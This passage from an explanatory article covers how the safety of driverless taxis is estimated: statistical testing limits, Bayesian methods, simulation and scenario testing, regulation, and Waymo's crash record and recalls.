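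Developers fix bugs as they find them during testing, so failures usually become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to estimate how often the latest version will fail. If the curve falls steeply, developers might hope to reach a rate of one failure per billion hours long before they have done a billion hours of testing.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell very quickly, from 98% of inputs after its first correction to about 0.08% after its sixth. They extended the curve and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation requirement. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. (It matches the earlier figure by coincidence.) Across the six programs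 in the experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These estimates also assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data, which nobody could check without doing the testing. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for a program that runs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. Flight control and driving software process many inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them.

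### Counting what the developers knew beforehand

All these calculations assume we know nothing about the taxi's safety before it starts driving. But its developers have already reviewed the design, checked the brakes and run the software through simulations, and it seems wasteful to ignore that work.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to include evidence from before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor made up for convenience.

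*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to deal with the choice of prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that this taxi is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so that an arbitrary choice can't make the taxi look safer than the evidence allows.

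In this example, the least favourable prior gives a 90% probability that the taxi is exactly 100 times safer than people and a 10% probability that it is only just worse than people. Before any driving, the odds that it is safe enough are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A fleet at the human rate has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a fleet 100 times safer has a 99% chance, so a clean record over that distance is 2.1 times as likely from the safer fleet. Multiplying the starting odds by 2.1 gives the required 19 to 1, so 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

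The saving comes almost entirely from the assessor's 90% starting confidence. If the assessor starts out 10% sure, Zhao and colleagues find that the fleet must drive 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock require. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million miles, and one who starts at 95% doesn't need the fleet to drive at all.

To justify 90% confidence, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a safety subsystem without machine learning, such as a simple runtime monitor, and checking how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to be sound. But driverless taxis have few such predecessors, and the monitor still depends on sensors that may miss the truck. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to support beliefs this strong still needs investigation.

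Strong prior confidence in the taxi's safety also increases the driving needed after a death. With the 90% prior and one death, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the claim that the taxi is at least as safe as people, compared with 435 million by Kalra and Paddock's method. The assessor said the taxi was probably at least 100 times safer than people, which includes the possibility that it is almost perfect. If a safe taxi would hardly ever kill anyone, even one death is strong evidence that the taxi is unsafe.

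Choosing the least favourable prior does not always protect the assessor either. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. After a long clean run, it fails once. If the log records only "one failure", a finite number of further correct decisions restores the assessor's 95% confidence. But if the log records that the failure was a false alarm, no number of correct decisions restores it on the same prior beliefs, because the assessor never ruled out that a good monitor produces no false alarms at all. A company that keeps only a total count of failures may therefore be overrating its software without knowing it. To recover from the failure legitimately, the assessor would have to justify a minimum rate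 for each kind of error.

### Opening the black box

Another objection to Kalra and Paddock is that they treat the car as a black box, counting only miles and deaths. Engineers can also inspect the code, measure how early the car detects a cyclist, and study thousands of near misses for every fatal crash. Aircraft manufacturers likewise don't wait for wings to fail in flight to establish how strong they are.

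This is a fair criticism of the 275 million miles taken alone, but the critics are mostly repeating Kalra and Paddock's own conclusion. Kalra and Paddock argue that developers can't rely on test driving, and they recommend simulation, staged scenarios and mathematical modelling in addition.

What engineers see inside a system is harder to turn into a failure rate. Butler and Finelli examined the most promising method of their day, which estimates the reliability of each part and uses those estimates to calculate the reliability of the whole. In their example, three versions of a program vote once a second, and each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If they don't, it could fail anywhere from once in 100 hours to never, depending on how often two versions err together. As with Mobileye's two perception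 systems, measuring how often that happens would take about as long as testing the whole system directly.

Even a long test can mislead testers about how often two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in 10 million, testers could run them side by side for 100 years without seeing a joint failure. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of 1,000.

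Near misses are more common than deaths, but they are hard to convert into a death rate. In tests with a safety driver, testers usually count disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. Zhao and colleagues warn against using these to show that a car is safe. A nervous driver takes over when nothing is wrong, and an inattentive one misses a danger that happens to end well. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, so disengagements can fall faster than the danger does.

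Inspecting a vehicle's internal workings is still the best way to find and correct a fault. A reviewer could spot the error in the wet-slope formula by reading it, without any test driving. But a reviewer who finds ten faults still doesn't know how many remain, or how often those will cause a failure.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the probability of a death is the same in every mile. This means that the taxi and its driving conditions must not change, and that the test miles must resemble the miles it will drive in service. The last requirement is probably the easiest to violate without noticing.

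Suppose a self-driving taxi kills 0.5 people per 100 million miles by day and 3 by night (invented figures). Its developers do 5% of their testing at night and measure an overall rate of 0.625, well below the human rate of 1.09. In service, 30% of the driving is at night, so the rate rises to 1.25, above the human rate. The car is the same and the test data were accurate, but the test included a much smaller share of night driving than the taxi does in service.

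More miles of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Testers can reduce the problem by recording the light, weather and type of road for each mile and weighting the results to match the expected service. This works only for conditions they thought to record, and it leaves few miles in the conditions that matter most. In a test of 275 million miles with 5% at night, fewer than 14 million would be night miles.

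The human death rate used for comparison also depends on which road users, roads and years it covers. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, and it includes motorways and country roads that a city taxi may never use. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting people. If a fleet takes ten years to show that it beats the human rate, that rate may be out of date by then.

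Miles are not fully independent either. If 500 taxis drive through the same hour of freezing rain, a weakness on ice can show up in many of them at once, but it won't show up in any of them during a winter without freezing rain. Their combined mileage therefore provides less information than the formula implies.

### After an update or a move to a new city

Developers retrain a self-driving taxi's networks, correct mistakes and sometimes replace the computer. Strictly, each change creates a different system, so the count of failure-free miles goes back to zero. A taxi that never changed would be easier to assess, but it would keep its faults.

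Repeating this test for every version of the software is impractical. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each driving 200 miles a day, covers 18 million miles a month and would need about 15 months to reach 275 million. If the developers update the software every month, no version will reach that total. Counting miles driven by earlier versions is just as hard to defend, because an update can introduce a fault. The A320 computers had a long service record, yet Airbus's remedy in 2025 was to return to the previous version of the software.

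A general trend of improvement doesn't prove that the latest version is safe. Zhao and colleagues point out that a failure rate can fall year after year even though some updates make it worse, and passengers' risk depends on the latest version. A growth model would reflect a bad update only after the failures had started.

They propose asking the assessor how sure she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Take the taxi that has driven 69 million miles without a death and has just reached 95% confidence. To make the same claim for the updated version, the fleet must drive further:

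| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A single percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. In the last row, the updated taxi needs more than twice as many miles as the original did with no driving record. This is because the assessor started with a 90% belief that the original was 100 times safer than people, but knows only that the update is probably no worse than the original. If the developers can repeat the whole verification for the new version and justify the 90% again, they are better off starting afresh with 69 million miles.

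The same figures apply when the same taxi moves to another city and the assessor asks whether the new streets are at least as easy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a smaller change, in which a vehicle stays in one city and the season changes from winter to summer. In their invented data, 14% of winter situations are difficult and 9% of summer ones, so they take it as 90% certain that summer is no worse. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 in summer. They also find that the benefit levels off, so a company can't make up for missing summer experience by driving through more winters. It would be hard to justify the reverse assumption, that winter is no worse than summer. Their method does not yet cover software updates.

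Developers can better justify carrying evidence over when they know exactly what changed. If an update only alters how the taxi chooses a parking space, last year's evidence about emergency braking should still count, provided the two parts of the program are separate. That separation is hard to establish in a large neural network, because retraining it on pictures of scooters may also change how it responds to wheelchairs. Keeping the same safety monitor helps somewhat, but Zhao and colleagues note that changing the planner also changes the mistakes the monitor has to catch. A monitor that caught every error of the old planner may never have been tested on the kind the new one makes.

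*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends assessing the impact of each change to a system, planning which tests to repeat, and updating and approving the written safety argument before the change process ends. It also warns that a gradual rollout puts several versions on the road at once, so developers have to check that they behave safely towards one another.

A gradual rollout has a large advantage, however, because the developers need to be confident only about the next stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet with 10 million failure-free miles has a 91% chance of completing the next million without a failure, but only a 9% chance of completing the next 100 million. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method by Bishop and colleagues for limiting the risk during such a rollout. The company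 starts with a few taxis and adds more as the record grows. People near the first taxis are still part of an experiment with an unknown outcome, but a bad version has fewer chances to hurt someone before the company withdraws it. The company loses this protection if it updates every taxi on the same night.

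## What can simulation and staged tests show?

Even a gradual rollout exposes the first passengers to whatever the developers have missed, so developers try to find faults earlier, in tests where a failure hurts nobody. These tests range from single parts on a bench to complete cars on public roads. The more realistic tests take longer and give testers less control over what happens.

### From the bench to the road

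In fault injection, engineers break a part on purpose, or imitate the signals of a broken part, and watch how the rest of the system responds. They might cut the power to one of the taxi's steering controllers halfway through a bend. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, they can do this in a laboratory with the real controllers and computer while a program simulates the car and the street. Fault injection can supply the coverage figure used in the redundancy formulas. If engineers inject 1,000 faults and the detector recognises 990, its coverage of those faults is 99%.

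Real faults may be stranger than the ones testers inject. If a tester had unplugged one air data unit on the Qantas 72 aircraft, the flight control computers would probably have coped. To expose the gap in their logic, the tester would have had to think to inject two false spikes with exactly the right spacing. The number of combinations also grows quickly as more parts fail together. A system with 200 parts has 19,900 possible pairs of failed parts and about 1.3 million groups of three.

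In replay testing, developers feed new driving software the sensor recordings from earlier drives and examine what it detects and decides. Webb and colleagues, in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, value this method because it scales well and individual developers can run it themselves. It works well for testing perception, since people can label the recordings and check whether the new version finds a cyclist that the old one missed. It is less suitable for testing driving decisions, because the recorded road users cannot react to the software. If the new version brakes where the old one drove on, the recorded car behind keeps going and may pass straight through the braking car. From then on, developers need a simulation in which the other road users respond.

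In a full simulation, developers can stage thousands of dangerous encounters and repeat them for every software version. By 2020 Waymo had driven billions of simulated miles, compared with 20 million on real roads. But a simulator includes only the effects its builders modelled. If they left out the spray behind a truck, the simulated tests won't show how spray degrades the taxi's lidar on a wet motorway.

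Tests on a closed course use real tyres, brakes and sunlight. Test staff drive the other cars, and mannequins replace pedestrians in scenes too dangerous for people. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's staff first rehearse each scene with only one participant moving at a time. Some scenes need a tram or an unusual junction that the track doesn't have. The number of runs is also small. If the taxi passes the same test in all of 20 runs, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it fails that test less than about 14% of the time.

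Only public roads supply unplanned events. During road trials, a safety driver takes over when something looks dangerous, which protects people but means that nobody sees what the software would have done. Waymo therefore runs a "what if" simulation from the moment of the takeover to predict whether the car would have hit anything if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) counts these predicted contacts along with the real ones. It reports no cases of the car leaving the road or hitting a fixed object, both common in human driving, but the car was still involved in collisions caused by other drivers' behaviour.

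Combining real driving with simulation is more credible than simulation alone, because the software actually drove nearly all the miles. However, the simulated seconds probably include most of the dangerous ones, and their outcome depends on assumptions about people, such as how soon the driver behind would have braked.

### Where scenarios come from

Most simulated miles would be uneventful, like most real ones, so testers often skip them. In scenario-based testing, each run starts shortly before a possible conflict, such as a car turning left across the taxi's path. Testers then vary conditions such as speed, distance and light.

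Waymo used a test of this kind before it began driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix. The test covers the responder role, in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light at speed, and the car has to brake or swerve. Kusano and colleagues drew the scenarios from several sources:

- **Expert analysis.** Engineers combine types of road user, starting positions, manoeuvres and road layouts. They delete combinations that cannot cause a conflict or that lie outside the operational design domain, and add complications such as a steep slope, low sun or a hidden pedestrian.
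- **Crash data.** Police databases help them check that no known type of crash is missing. These contain little about the last seconds before impact, so the engineers also use recordings from studies that fitted cameras and sensors to ordinary people's cars.
- **Driving logs.** When a test car meets a conflict that isn't in the library, the engineers add it, along with variations.

The engineers can turn a recording of a safe encounter into a dangerous simulated one. Two drivers first pass each other on the track with plenty of room. The engineers then move the recorded car closer or speed it up in the simulator until the taxi has to make an emergency manoeuvre.

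Waymo wants results within several weeks of choosing a software candidate, so it can't test every combination. It selects representative cases across many types of conflict and avoids using too many that are very easy or impossible to survive, since any competent driver would get the same result in those.

### Scoring the car against a model driver

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a collision in a test doesn't necessarily mean that the software drove badly. Waymo therefore runs each scenario again with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. The model's reaction times come from data on human drivers, but no real person is that attentive all the time. Waymo also simulates the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best of the three outcomes, whereas a human driver has to choose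 without knowing the results.

To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model in each group of related scenarios, in both total and serious collisions. It must also do so for all vehicles combined, and for all pedestrians and cyclists combined. A collision with another vehicle counts as serious if the estimated chance of a serious injury is at least 5%. For a child on foot, the threshold is 1.5%.

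Grouping prevents a good record with cars from hiding a poor one with cyclists, but it can still hide smaller weaknesses. For example, the model driver might have 40 collisions in a group of 200 scenarios. If the taxi avoids 20 of those but has 15 collisions that the model avoids, it passes with 35. If all 15 happen in low sun, the taxi has a serious weakness that the total doesn't show.

Waymo also chooses how quickly the model reacts, and it sets a stricter standard for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 4.5 metres in a quarter of a second, so the chosen reaction time can determine whether the taxi passes the test.

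A companion paper by John Scanlon and colleagues (2022) compared Waymo's system with the model driver in simulated reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In the responder role, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk and Waymo's system prevented 93%. This is a good result against a demanding standard, but Waymo designed the test, ran it in its own simulator and kept the detailed scenarios private, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

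Passing the test doesn't establish a crash rate either, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur in traffic. The test also leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately, and any later crash that an evasive manoeuvre causes. If the taxi swerves around a cyclist and a truck in the next lane hits it, the test doesn't count that collision.

### Importance sampling

To get a crash rate from staged events, testers need to know how much more often they have staged each event than it happens in traffic. Importance sampling uses that ratio. The testers make dangerous events common in the simulator, then give each result a weight:

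weight = real frequency of the event / its frequency in the simulator

Suppose the car ahead of the taxi brakes very hard in one of every 10,000 trips, the taxi hits it in one of every 100 such cases, and no other crashes occur. The true rate is then one crash in a million trips. A simulator that copied real traffic would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes. With importance sampling, the testers need far fewer:

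1. They make the car ahead brake hard in half of all simulated trips, 5,000 times as often as in real traffic.
2. They run 10,000 trips. About 5,000 include hard braking, and about 50 of those end in a crash.
3. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002.
4. The weighted total is 50 × 0.0002, or 0.01 crashes in 10,000 trips, which is one in a million.

Shuo Feng and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), used machine learning to decide when the simulated drivers around a car should do something dangerous. They tested a real automated vehicle on physical tracks while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. They reported that this method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

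The speed-up depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. In the example, a trip without hard braking has a weight of about 2. If one of those 5,000 trips ended in a crash, the estimate would jump from one in a million to about one in 5,000. If the software has a rare weakness in ordinary driving, most test campaigns will miss it and report a rate that is too low. If hard braking is twice as common as the testers think, the true crash rate is also twice their estimate. Importance sampling also can't produce events that the simulator doesn't include.

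### Does the simulator match the street?

Developers check a simulator by running the same test in it and on a track. If the taxi brakes hard from 40 miles an hour on the track, the simulated taxi should slow down in the same way and stop in the same place. If the simulated brakes slow the taxi by 7 metres per second every second, but the real figure is 6, the simulated taxi will stop nearly 4 metres too soon, and could miss a pedestrian whom the real taxi would hit.

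Braking is relatively easy to check in simulation. Perception is harder, because the simulator has to reproduce the noise and blind spots of each sensor. Kusano and colleagues criticise simpler simulations that ignore perception or reduce it to a correction factor. Their own simulations mostly start from real sensor recordings, with fully artificial ones used for scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage. Other people's behaviour is probably the hardest part, since a driver who brakes in one test might swerve in the next.

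A simulator's accuracy in one condition is weak evidence of its accuracy in another. One that matches 100 real stops on dry roads may still mispredict stops on ice. Developers can't fully validate simulations of the most dangerous situations, because they would have to stage the crashes that the simulator was meant to replace.

Since 2025, developers have also used generated worlds, in which a neural network trained on recordings produces the sensor data. In older simulators, engineers specify the shapes, materials and rules of motion. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve introduced in March 2025, generates video for several camera views at once. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026 and built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produces camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

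Such models make it much easier to create a scene that no test car has recorded, and they may narrow the visual gap between simulation and reality. They also make validation harder. An engineer can look up the friction coefficient in an older simulator, but a neural network has no single number to inspect. A generated puddle may look convincing and still reflect laser light unlike any real puddle. If the networks that generate the scenes and drive the taxi learned from the same recordings, they may also share the same gaps. The elephant's real-world frequency is also unknown, so engineers cannot weight that scene in importance sampling.

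### How many situations remain untested?

Testers can estimate how often they will meet something new without knowing what it will be. The method, the Good-Turing estimate, comes from the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / all events seen

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 120 types have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. The estimate comes from removing a random event from the log and treating it as the next one. That event would be new only if it was the only example of its type, which is true of 120 of the 10,000. If the fleet logs 1,000 such events a day, about a dozen new types should appear tomorrow.

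The estimate holds only if future events come from the same mixture as the logged ones, so it doesn't carry over to a new city. It also depends on how engineers classify events. They will get a lower figure if they count "animal on the road" as one type than if they list dogs, deer and swans separately.

The 1.2% of events that are of a new type can still cause most of the crashes. Suppose the developers have worked on the known types until only one such event in 100,000 ends in a crash, but one in 1,000 events of a new type does. The new types then cause more than half of all crashes.

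Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco outage, made a related argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He argued that if there are a great many types of dangerous surprise, each extremely rare, developers can't make a vehicle acceptably safe just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. The invented figures below compare two taxis that each meet a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. Their developers drive 300 million miles and perfectly fix every type they see.

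| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Types seen during the test | 95% | 0.3% |
| Distance between surprises afterwards | 20 million miles | 1.003 million miles |

In the second case, the developers fix about 300 problems and the taxi is hardly any safer. Nobody knows which column is closer to real traffic, but a Good-Turing estimate that barely falls as the log grows would suggest the second column. Koopman argues that a vehicle must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar and respond cautiously, which is difficult for a detector that can give wrong answers with high confidence.

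### When the test becomes the target

A fixed set of scenarios becomes less informative the more developers use it. If the taxi fails 100 of 1,000 scenarios, the developers will study those 100 and change the software until it passes. The taxi will then score 100% whether they fixed the underlying weaknesses or only tuned the software to those particular junctions. To tell which, someone has to test the taxi on similar scenarios that the developers haven't seen.

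Companies can also cheat on tests. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. A driverless car could perform unusually well on a track without such software if its developers spent more effort on the published tests than on anything else. Regulators can reduce the problem by choosing some tests themselves and by examining how the company works.

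### What UN and EU rules ask for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines several kinds of evidence for approving driverless systems. Officials review the manufacturer's hazard analysis and test results, and audit its processes for managing safety. They then test selected functions on a track and check the car's behaviour in real traffic. They also imitate a fault in an individual unit, so evidence about combinations of faults must come mainly from the manufacturer's analysis.

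Manufacturers may use simulation, especially for scenes that are difficult to stage, but they have to show that its results agree with physical tests for the same scenario. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests on the official list. Officials can add unlisted scenarios, which makes it harder for manufacturers to prepare only for the listed tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment, added detailed tests for cars that park themselves. In one, testers place a small object behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in a parking space, and the car must stop for it each time. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, as specified by the manufacturer. The test can confirm the manufacturer's claim, but officials still have to judge whether a system that detects a child of that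 size might miss a smaller one. The amendment leaves the pass and fail criteria to officials.

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first is a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes a combination of simulation, track tests and real-world tests. Authorities may demand further tests, but the draft set no numerical performance thresholds. The second set, draft UN Regulation 185, was still pending in October. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

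Japan's representative told the forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. This approach is sensible for systems that differ so much in design and conditions of use, and it prevents manufacturers from designing systems just to pass a short list of tests. But two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and the quality of their decisions depends heavily on whether they have the staff to scrutinize a manufacturer's simulator.

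The drafters are already working on a second phase. The European Commission's proposals of 2 October, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A track test of one car could not have revealed a fleet-wide stoppage like the one in Wuhan.

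## What risk has remained on public roads after testing?

Crash records from ordinary service include the situations that simulators and test tracks left out. The most detailed public record of a driverless fleet comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, with far fewer harmful crashes than human drivers have over the same distance in the same places.

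| Crashes in which | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or suffers a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| An airbag deploys in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that other road users caused. The percentages imply about three serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, and about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024. The estimate for serious crashes is less certain because there were so few. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average number of serious crashes over this distance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. For injuries of any severity, the range is only 79% to 85%.

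The results have been steady as the fleet has grown. Waymo's figures for the 170.7 million miles to December 2025 showed reductions of 92%, 82% and 83% for the first three rows. They also imply three serious crashes, so the next 100 million miles seem to have added none, while human drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Waymo's count may still rise, because it needs the police report before it classifies a crash as serious, and some reports arrive late.

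### Building the human benchmark

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper from 2025, used the same basic method for the first 56.7 million miles. It has four steps:

1. The researchers take police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.
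2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than they have, yet a count of crashes would make it look twice as bad.
3. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile.
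4. For injuries of any severity, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

Without the last step, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, which must report to NHTSA every crash with an alleged injury. The choice of location matters about as much. The human rate in San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so the Bay Area accounts for over half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but less than a third of the miles. If its human rate were 2.49, as in Los Angeles, the overall advantage would be 73%.

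The confidence intervals account for chance but not for errors of this kind. However, the injury benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel Waymo's advantage, and none of the known weaknesses would inflate it by nearly that much.

### Who has checked the figures?

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, but they also publish the mileage and a list of the crashes, so outsiders can repeat it. Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Compared with people in recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so old cars explain little of the difference. Swiss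 Re collaborated with Waymo on the study, so it is not fully independent.

The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year because it had more cars on the road. The analysis supports the trend in Waymo's figures but doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers.

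Critics can fairly object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. These are good reasons for using the benchmark, but the result shows only that the taxis crash less than drivers as a whole, and their advantage over a careful driver is probably smaller.

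Another objection is that a taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, which answers most of the objection. The comparison still can't account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and none of the five areas gets much snow. It also pools every version of the software, so good results from several versions could obscure a bad recent one.

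### Why deaths remain unsettled

Waymo includes deaths in its serious crashes but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference from human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range for the US since 2014 that includes 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause 2.4 deaths in 200 million miles, a distance Waymo reached in February 2026. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 9% chance (e^(−2.4)) of driving that far without a death. At 271.3 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 3.3 and the chance of none is about 4%.

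A record without any deaths would therefore only just reach significance at the 95% level. Waymo's totals don't establish such a record, because the three or so serious crashes could include anywhere from zero to three fatal ones. Zero would be encouraging, but three would be close to what human drivers would produce.

The national rate is also only a rough comparison for these taxis, because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles' involvement in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure includes one death, but two vehicles have been involved in a fatal crash. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them when its vehicles have driven more miles.

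### School buses, floods and a hidden police officer

Some harm may remain even when a car drives well. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), Waymo says that the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. Federal investigators are still examining the crash.

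Other incidents involved mistakes that most drivers would not make. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) describes collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. NHTSA said several of the incidents it was investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Waymo has since filed recalls for several other kinds of mistake.

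**School buses.** Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo taxis stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes this to a software release that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The software had long included a feature that keeps the taxi from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as blocking the bus and moved the taxi on.

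Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district alone had documented 19 incidents. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions at least five violations after the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after the remedy date.

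On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood while it worked on a permanent remedy. These limits were apparently not enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were entering flooded streets.

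**Hand signals.** On 8 May 2026, a Waymo taxi stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the taxi moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A person would remember the officer's instruction, but software has to store it and apply a rule for when it expires. Waymo began releasing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash.

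The sensors worked in all three cases, and the software registered the bus, the water and the officer. It then gave too much weight to another goal in the first case, chose too weak a response in the second and dropped an instruction too soon in the third. A second lidar would not have helped, except perhaps by giving the last taxi a better view of the crossing vehicle.

### Closed freeway lanes, from April to November 2026

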